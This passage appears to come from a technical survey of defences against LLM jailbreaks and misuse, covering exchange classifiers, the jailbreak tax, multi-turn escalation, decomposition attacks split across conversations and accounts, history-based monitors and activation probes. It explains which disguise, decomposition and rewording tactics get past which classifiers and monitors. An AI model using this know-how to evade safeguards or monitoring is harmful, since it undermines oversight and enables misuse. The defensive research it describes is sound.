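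### Judging the answer together with the prompt

An answer in coded vocabulary can look innocent to an output classifier that doesn't see the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that certain kitchen ingredients stand for certain chemicals. The answer then reads like a recipe, and a real recipe could contain exactly the same words. A larger classifier would do no better, because the information that distinguishes the two is in the prompt.

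Cunningham and colleagues note that this applies to only some disguises. Anyone who knows a standard encoding can decode an answer written in it without seeing the prompt, so a better classifier could help there. The first system could rely only on its input classifier against coded vocabulary.

The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, so its input includes both the coded text and the key. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the guarded model has to put the pieces together. As it begins to answer, it often writes out the assembled question or reply in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier was trained to block.

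Anthropic did this by running an ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the answer as well as the prompt, with no special training method. The safeguards used about 50% more compute than the previous pair of classifiers, which had a smaller model checking outputs, but human testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query.

The exchange classifier in this test saw the whole exchange, but it was much smaller than the model it guarded, Claude Opus 4, so a code that only the larger model can follow could still defeat it. A company can block all text that looks encoded, regardless of its content, but this would produce many false alarms because programmers handle encoded data every day.

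### The jailbreak tax

Disguise also has a cost for the attacker. The guarded model has to decode the question, solve it and often encode the answer, and it makes more mistakes along the way. The usual measure of this jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{a_0 - a_J}{a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on a set of questions without the jailbreak, and $a_J$ is its accuracy with the jailbreak. Testers use harmless questions so that refusals don't affect the result.

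By this measure, Claude Opus 4 lost 34% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under one disguise attack and 56% under the other. Guessing would have meant a loss of about 66%. Cunningham and colleagues did not find these losses reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks made them think attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

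The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the others used methods such as role-play or added text. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, through its bug bounty programme or at outside testing organisations. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

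Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points). The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 points). Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the strong model than to use a weaker one that answers freely.

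Much of the difference comes from decoding. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance only slightly for any model stronger than Haiku. But decoding doesn't explain the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and others, who found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in it.

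The tax depends on a weakness that developers remove as they improve their models, so a safety argument based on one model's losses may fail for its successor. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise companies not to count on the tax in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

The average also includes many jailbreaks that no longer work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got through Anthropic's current biology classifier. A few complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An attacker can avoid most of that loss by not disguising the question. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question in plain words, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Pushing the classifier's score lower did not make the model's answers any worse.

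The tax may matter more in long tasks. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and 12.0% on the one that requires the least. Small losses can also compound over many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time. If its accuracy at each step falls by 7.7%, to about 88%, it completes all ten about 27% of the time. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

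Even this does not hold for every attack, since the universal jailbreak that OpenAI found left GPT-5.6 Sol's success on cybersecurity tasks almost unchanged. The loss in performance has to be measured for each combination of model, jailbreak and task. Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions match those on harmful ones.

### Escalation within one conversation

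In gradual escalation, the user writes in plain text, starting with innocent questions and asking for slightly more each time, building on what the model has already written. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) explains that no single turn looks unsafe, and that the harmful content appears only after the conversation has built up enough context. A late message may say little more than "continue with the second point", which a filter that reads one message at a time cannot recognize as part of a harmful request.

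Giving a filter the whole conversation may not be enough if it was trained on single messages. *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that even when such filters receive the full history, their verdicts don't account for how one turn leads to the next.

Detectors trained on whole conversations do better, at least on collected examples. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built one that condenses each turn and then looks for patterns across turns. In a static test on 14,038 conversations, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. That was 0.07 higher than the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tried, and the detector had half the false positive rate.

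When the model is an agent, the time of the flag matters too, because nobody can recall stolen data once it has left. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, propose to count a flag as well timed only if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. They call this interval the harm window, W. If $t^*$ is the point of the first flag, a good monitor solves

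$$\max\; P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{any flag} \mid \text{harmless}) \le 0.1$$

Researchers tested 17 monitors, mostly general language models with different instructions, on simulated agent sessions in which a user fed in a harmful task piece by piece. Most of the monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful sessions. But the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. When it missed the window, it nearly always came too early.

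An early flag may not be a failure, since many of those that Pramod and colleagues inspected concerned preparatory steps, and a security team might welcome the warning. A second test is more worrying, because most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm followed. Some of their apparent success at catching divided tasks may therefore come from reacting to how the conversation sounds. The monitors were also allowed a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for a filter that blocks users.

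Activation detectors can also follow long sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for coding agents that flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them as long as a million tokens. Without monitoring, attacks succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With the probe, 16 behaviours still had at least one successful attack that it failed to flag. The probe lost its advantage on short, isolated requests, where three language-model classifiers that read text did better at low false positive rates.

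### Tasks divided between conversations

A filter that reads an entire conversation still has no access to the user's other conversations. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into smaller questions, asks each one separately and combines the answers. A weak model that never refuses can split the task and combine the answers, while a strong model answers the questions.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They define the uplift from a strong model as

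$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model and with the weak model alone. For a fair test, the questions had to be too hard for weak models, answerable by strong ones and harmful enough that safety-trained models refuse them. Out of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions passed every filter.

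The table shows the percentage of these multiple-choice questions that each attack answered correctly. The weak model was an open model with 7 billion parameters, and each attack could call the strong model twelve times per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best single-prompt jailbreak | Gradual escalation | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
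| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

Decomposition beat the other attacks by a large margin only on GPT-5, which resisted those attacks best, and by a moderate margin on o3. On most of the other models, a good single-prompt jailbreak did about as well or better. This fits the idea that splitting a task helps mainly by avoiding refusals. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller questions, but only about 1% of the originals. When the strong model would answer the original question directly, splitting it made the results worse. Against a well-defended model, decomposition may still be an attacker's best option.

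Since 2025 researchers have repeated the experiment with agents that can use real software. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, wrote 253 harmful tasks for an agent working in a simulated company, such as falsifying records or stealing data. A language model split each task into six parts on average, and the agent got the parts one by one, with its conversation history cleared in between. Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split, these six refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in using the software.

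The text classifiers Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian each labelled about 97% of the parts harmless when given them one at a time. People who checked a sample nearly always agreed, so the classifiers were right by the usual standard. However, Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split cleanly, and not every harmful project will. Nearly half of the tasks concerned financial crime or tampering with audit records, whereas companies aim their strictest classifiers at weapons and cyberattacks.

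*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of delivering the same divided task. Across nine models and two kinds of harm, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came in successive turns, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh conversation. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were no more vulnerable to the divided version. For the other seven, the safeguards evidently worked better when more of the task appeared together.

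### Monitoring a user's whole history

The natural response to divided requests is to give the monitor the user's history from all conversations. If the monitor keeps only the latest messages, an attacker can easily defeat it by flooding it with harmless ones. Brown and colleagues instead scored every prompt, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious for each user and had a language model judge them together. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless requests could still drive up the false positive rate.

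Ranking messages by suspicion has a deeper problem, which is that the parts of a well-divided task may not look suspicious at all. The detector that Isak and Dressman built keeps a record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that a given kind of attack requires. For each conversation $j$, a language model reads only the answers and produces a list $v_j$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every component that the answers supplied. The user's total is

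$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_n$$

where ∨ means "or", so a component counts if any conversation supplied it. The system flags the user when V covers a large enough fraction of some attack. Harmless conversations cannot dilute the total, and repeated ones add nothing to it.

In a test of 336 scenarios, this method caught 75.0% of the attacks, while judging each conversation separately caught 44.6%. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, but it caught fewer when the attacker flooded it with copies of one message. The method can find only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance. The test also did not settle how often it would raise false alarms about people such as a web developer who legitimately asks for a login page one day and for code that sends email the next. The harmless cases were general chatbot conversations and failed attacks, which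 probably included few people like that.

### Tasks divided between accounts and companies

Keeping a history for each user helps only if the attacker uses a single account. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets worldwide. Their own software split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse only later, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

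The same paper reproduces the method in a laboratory. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the supervisor and gave narrow tasks to copies of GPT-5.2, none of which received the overall goal. The open model alone solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises, while the combination solved 37% to 40%. A standard monitor that read one session at a time caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over many.

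To connect the sessions, Brown and colleagues turn each new request into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The system compares it with the centres $c_j$ of existing groups of requests and finds the closest:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \,\langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

If the closest group is too far away, the request starts a new group. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Only about 1% of requests are noticeably delayed.

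The system caught more attacks than the standard monitor, but the improvement was limited. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% while refusing a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one and a false positive rate of 1.47%, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%. That false positive rate is almost thirty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags, and harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than one in a hundred.

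Six people with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They could delay detection by describing related jobs in different words, so that the monitor put them in different groups. The researchers changed the grouping in response. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variants of the same trick from several accounts, and these variants resemble one another.

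Such systems don't help when an attacker splits a task among models from several companies, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own model. The supervisor in the experiment was an open model that anyone can run privately, so no provider could see the whole plan.

### When the harm lies in the user's purpose

Some requests are harmful only because of who makes them. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Hunters and holidaymakers could ask the same questions for harmless reasons. Harmless and harmful requests overlap much more in computer security, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

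This overlap was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On June 12, the government placed both under export controls that barred access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

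The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

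The request had got past the filters, which is one condition for a successful jailbreak, and the disagreement was over another, whether the answer was harmful. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that this margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon researchers had only got past the blocks on these probably harmless requests. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. Still, the comparison with weaker models is the right test of how much an attacker would gain.

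Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The company admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Poireault (2026) also noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A maintainer and an intruder can send the same code with the same question, so a classifier that reads the exchange can't block the intruder without also blocking the maintainer.

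Two of Anthropic's other measures deal with this problem more directly. It releases Mythos 5 separately and decides who can use it by checking who they are. It is also drafting a proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A request would score low if any small model would give the same answer, even if it got past every filter.

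### Hidden meaning and missing meaning

A guarded model has to recover the meaning of a disguised request to answer it well. If it cannot, the attacker gets a poor answer, which accounts for much of the jailbreak tax. When a disguise succeeds, the harmful meaning is missing from the text that the filter reads, but the model must have recovered it in some form, so the defender can still look for it inside the model.

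A model can answer each part of a divided task without representing the whole, so its activations may not reveal the harmful purpose. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of a small model, Llama-3-8B, for several kinds of prompt. Jailbreak prompts lay near the harmful questions that models refuse, while the parts of divided tasks lay mostly among harmless questions. The more finely the researchers split a task, the more harmless its parts looked. A two-dimensional plot from one small model is modest evidence, but it agrees with the results for text classifiers. When no part of the exchange carries the harmful meaning, a detector needs the user's other conversations or some knowledge of who the user is, which the model's activations cannot supply.

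## How a detector reads a model's activations

An activation detector turns the numbers that the guarded model computes at each token into a single decision to allow or stop the exchange. Probes are a very simple way to do this, and they differ mainly in how they combine evidence from many tokens.

### Building a probe

The developer runs exchanges labelled harmful or harmless through the guarded model and saves the activations from one or more layers. The model only has to process the recorded text, not generate more. At token t, one layer gives a vector $h_t$ of d numbers, where d is the model's width. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives a width of 5,376 for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

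A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad s_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

The developer finds w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them so that harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Training minimizes binary cross-entropy, the same measure of error used for Anthropic's text classifiers. The guarded model's weights stay fixed during this training. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a token's activations lie along it.

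The amount of training data varies widely. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used only 3,175 prompts to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a single layer halfway through the model. Because the more complex probes varied noticeably between training runs, they trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

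The last step is to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several validation sets:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The weight $c_i$ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. So they considered blocking ordinary requests at a given rate ten times worse than missing attacks at that rate. They report that an earlier weighting, which put even more emphasis on ordinary requests, led to extremely high rates of missed attacks.

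### From many token scores to one

A probe gives a score for every token, and a long conversation has many thousands of tokens. Suppose that a probe gives six tokens the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.5. The simplest rule takes the mean:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Averaging the token scores in this example gives 0.37, so the probe misses the two suspicious tokens. Developers often average the raw scores $z_t$ and apply σ afterwards, which gives 0.32. A mean probe is convenient to train because it needs only one stored vector per exchange, since scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. But a short harmful passage in a long harmless text barely changes the mean.

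Taking the maximum score instead would solve this problem, but a single stray high score could then trigger a false alarm. If each token of a harmless session had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a stray high score, a 100,000-token session would trigger a false alarm about 63% of the time.

An exponential moving average is a compromise between the two. It keeps a running value that moves part of the way towards each new score, and the final result is the highest value it reaches:

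$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad \text{result} = \max_t E_t$$

With the smoothing constant α at 0.5, the running values in the example are 0.05, 0.08, 0.49, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.25. The peak of 0.69 is above the threshold, so the probe flags the passage, one token later than a plain maximum would. If the third token alone had scored 0.9, the peak would have been 0.49 and the probe would not have flagged the passage. For their 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues trained a mean probe in the ordinary way and switched to the moving average only when using it. They set α to 0.5 because that worked best in early trials.

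A max-of-rolling-means probe treats short bursts in a similar way. It averages the scores inside a window of M tokens, slides the window along the text and takes the highest average:

$$\text{result} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=t-M+1}^{t} s_j$$

An old score always keeps some weight in the moving average, however small, whereas a window drops it completely after M tokens. The table compares the rules on the example and on the version with a single high score.

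| Rule | Two high scores in a row | One high score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Peak moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Highest mean over three tokens | 0.63 | 0.37 |

### Probes that learn which tokens matter

All of these rules treat every token alike, although a word such as "the" usually carries less information about harm than the name of a toxin. An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first turns the activations at each token into a shorter vector $y_t$. The probe then computes

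$$A = \frac{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}\,(v\cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}}$$

Like w, the vector v determines how harmful a token looks, while q determines how much the token counts. Training sets both. Most attention probes have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results.

The weights in an attention probe always sum to one, so a harmful passage can still get very little of the weight if the text is long enough. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a q·y of 5, which gives each a weight of about 148 before normalisation, and every other token has a weight of 1. The harmful passage gets 60% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.15% in a text of a million.

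Kramár and colleagues therefore combined attention with rolling windows. Their max-of-rolling-means attention probe applies attention only within each window and takes the highest result:

$$\text{result} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-M+1}^{t} e^{\,q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-M+1}^{t} e^{\,q\cdot y_j}}$$

The windowed attention probe used ten heads and windows of ten tokens. After training only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the attacks buried in very long prompts, while the plain attention probe missed 88% and the mean probe 99%. A linear probe with a moving average missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the windowed attention probe.

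Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at designs that replace the weighted average with maxima, much like one of the researchers' own designs. They warn that part of the apparent progress during the search came from random variation in the test scores.

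It might seem that an attention probe has to go back over the whole text whenever a new token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its previous result instead:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v\cdot y_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot y_{n+1}}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n+1} e^{\,q\cdot y_t}}$$

For each head, the system has to store only the current result and the sum in the denominator. The formula also explains the dilution problem. An attention probe is a moving average in which the newest token's share, β, tends to shrink as the text grows, whereas an ordinary moving average keeps that share fixed at α.

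A recurrent probe learns this share. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes one with about 350,000 adjustable weights, built by the company Reflection AI. It keeps a small memory made of several numbers, and the activations at each new token determine how much of the memory to replace. The probe can therefore hold on to an early clue, such as a statement of who owns a server, through many unrelated tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* also compares this design with those of three larger companies:

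| Developer | Processing of each token | How the probe combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Rolling mean or moving average | A turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention in windows, then maximum | A whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay, so older tokens count less | A turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | A single request, action or explanation |

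### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

The last column matters because a live detector has to score an answer before the answer is complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, each training label says whether a whole exchange is harmful, without marking where the harm begins. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory glassware. One goes on to describe a weapon and has the label 1, while the other remains innocent and has the label 0. If training applies the label to every token equally, the probe has to find the score p for the shared opening that minimises

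$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

The minimum is at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give a harmless paragraph a fairly high score because harmful exchanges sometimes begin with similar text.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes in that paper. One was to average the raw scores over a sliding window during training, with M = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

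This stops one odd token from dominating, so the probe has to find consistent evidence over several tokens. The other change was to give tokens different weights in the loss, depending on how harmful the probe currently rates them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\,\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\,\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

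Here τ is a temperature that controls how unequal the weights are, not the decision threshold from earlier. At the paper's setting of τ = 1, a token with a smoothed raw score of −4 gets about one three-thousandth of the weight of a token with a score of +4.

In the exchange that turns harmful, the probe can now rate the opening paragraph about glassware as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harmful part begins. In the innocent exchange, any confident false alarm gets most of the weight and incurs a large penalty. This matches live use, where one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

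The weighting is a softer version of the maximum that Anthropic used to train its first output classifier. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and at a very large τ all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues tried the older losses based on the maximum, which did worse. Combining smoothing and weighting worked better than either alone, but a window much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

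When the probe runs live, a moving average replaces the sliding window because it requires the system to store only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average, so the probe's training differs slightly from its use.

Cunningham and colleagues also joined the activations from every layer into one long vector. Each time they reduced the number of layers, more attacks got through. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, an all-layer linear probe would have about 333,000 weights, far fewer than the billions in a typical guard model. Reading every layer produces such large activation files that Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move the files in and out of storage. Kramár and colleagues use one layer and save its activations to disk so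 that they can test new designs quickly.

Reflection AI addressed the labelling problem with more detailed labels. A language model divided each recorded session into separate requests, actions and explanations, then labelled each piece by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's policy. Pieces for which the answers were inconclusive got no label and served only as context. The training set contained more than a million labelled pieces. In matched comparisons, these labels helped probes locate the harmful part of a session, while a single label for the whole session worked better for detecting whether it contained any harm. The detailed labels are therefore more worthwhile for a developer who wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment than for one who only wants a list of sessions to review.

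### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe that reads L layers of width d needs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues give

$$2Ld = 2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

and compare this with about 8 billion operations per token for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. The probe would then need about 21,000 times less computation. However, the dimensions they assume are wrong for this model. With the 62 layers and width of 5,376 that Ji lists, the figure is about 667,000 operations, and the probe needs about 12,000 times less computation. The correction makes no practical difference, since the guarded model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token.

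Counting a probe's operations leaves out the work of sending it activations and the wait for its score. Reflection AI measured this overhead on a model with about 500 billion parameters running on four graphics processors, holding back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the four processors, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Putting the probe on a fifth processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6% but required 25% more processors. These overheads are modest, though greater than the operation count suggests.

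Software is another obstacle. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that most tools for reading activations are meant for offline research and do not run inside the programs that serve models to many users at once. Those programs process tokens from many conversations together, so a detector has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which user. Khatri's open-source library does this and offers two ways to run a probe. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token but may slow the answer, while an asynchronous probe adds no delay but may flag the text after it has been sent. The operator also has to decide whether an answer should continue if an inline probe does not respond in time.

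### Reusing more of the guarded model

A retrained copy of the model's last layers can serve as a more powerful classifier than a probe. In their 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues pass the prompt through most of the guarded model as usual. The original last layers then produce the answer, while the retrained copy classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless. They preferred this to training the main model to do both jobs, because that could have affected its normal answers and would have made the classifier harder to update.

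The system adds a question to the end of the prompt about whether the conversation contains dangerous biological information, and the copy's retrained layers learn to answer "harmful" or "not". Retraining one layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier that needed 25% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results. Cunningham and colleagues put the compute for the one-layer version at 4.25% of the guarded model's, compared with 0.1% for a simple probe, but they call these figures illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

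This method needs the same kind of labelled data as a probe, plus full access to the model's weights and enough hardware to train its layers. Processing the extra question also adds a short delay. A "suffix probe" is a less demanding variant that adds the question but fits only a linear probe to the activations at its final token. The question tends to concentrate the relevant information there, so the probe doesn't need to combine scores from many tokens. The suffix probe performed about as well as the moving-average probe, with an illustrative overhead of 3%.

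Some researchers summarize the prompt without adding a question. They use the activations at its last token, because the model has processed the whole prompt by that point. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) fits a small neural network to the last token's activations at every layer. It discards layers whose outputs largely duplicate one another and combines the rest with logistic regression. The detector has fewer than 5 million parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds. It needs labelled prompts and access to the activations, but the guarded model doesn't have to be retrained.

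Other designs change the description of the activations before classifying them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat h$ to match h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Many of the resulting features correspond to a recognisable subject or type of text, so someone can inspect which features a detector relies on. Training the autoencoder takes a very large amount of text but no labels. The classifier on top of it still needs labelled examples, and the whole system needs access to the activations.

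The extra work may not improve detection. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, by Bricken and others and by Kantamneni and others, which found ordinary linear probes hard to outperform. The features were more useful for finding flaws in training data. For example, if most of the harmful examples share a format that the harmless ones lack, a probe may learn the format, and inspecting named features can reveal this.

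Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compress activations with tensor decomposition. For each layer, they stack the activations from N prompts of T tokens into a block of N × T × d numbers and approximate it as a sum of R simple patterns:

$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

The entries of $a_r$ measure how strongly each prompt shows pattern r, while $b_r$ and $c_r$ describe how the pattern is spread over the tokens and the activations. A lightweight classifier uses the R values for each prompt to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Only training the classifier requires labels; finding the patterns does not. The method uses the outputs of the model's attention mechanism as well as its ordinary activations, so it also requires full access to the model's internals.

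### Similarity to a refusal

All the classifiers described so far need labelled examples of harm. A developer can avoid most of the labelling by using the guarded model's own tendency to refuse. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that accept images as well as text.

They begin by collecting words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and represent them as a vector r with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry is 1 for a refusal token and 0 for any other. They then take the activations at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, and multiply them by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses only after its last layer to turn activations into scores for the next token. This gives a rough picture of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The refusal signal at layer ℓ is the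 cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones:

$$F_\ell = \frac{(W_U h_\ell)\cdot r}{\lVert W_U h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

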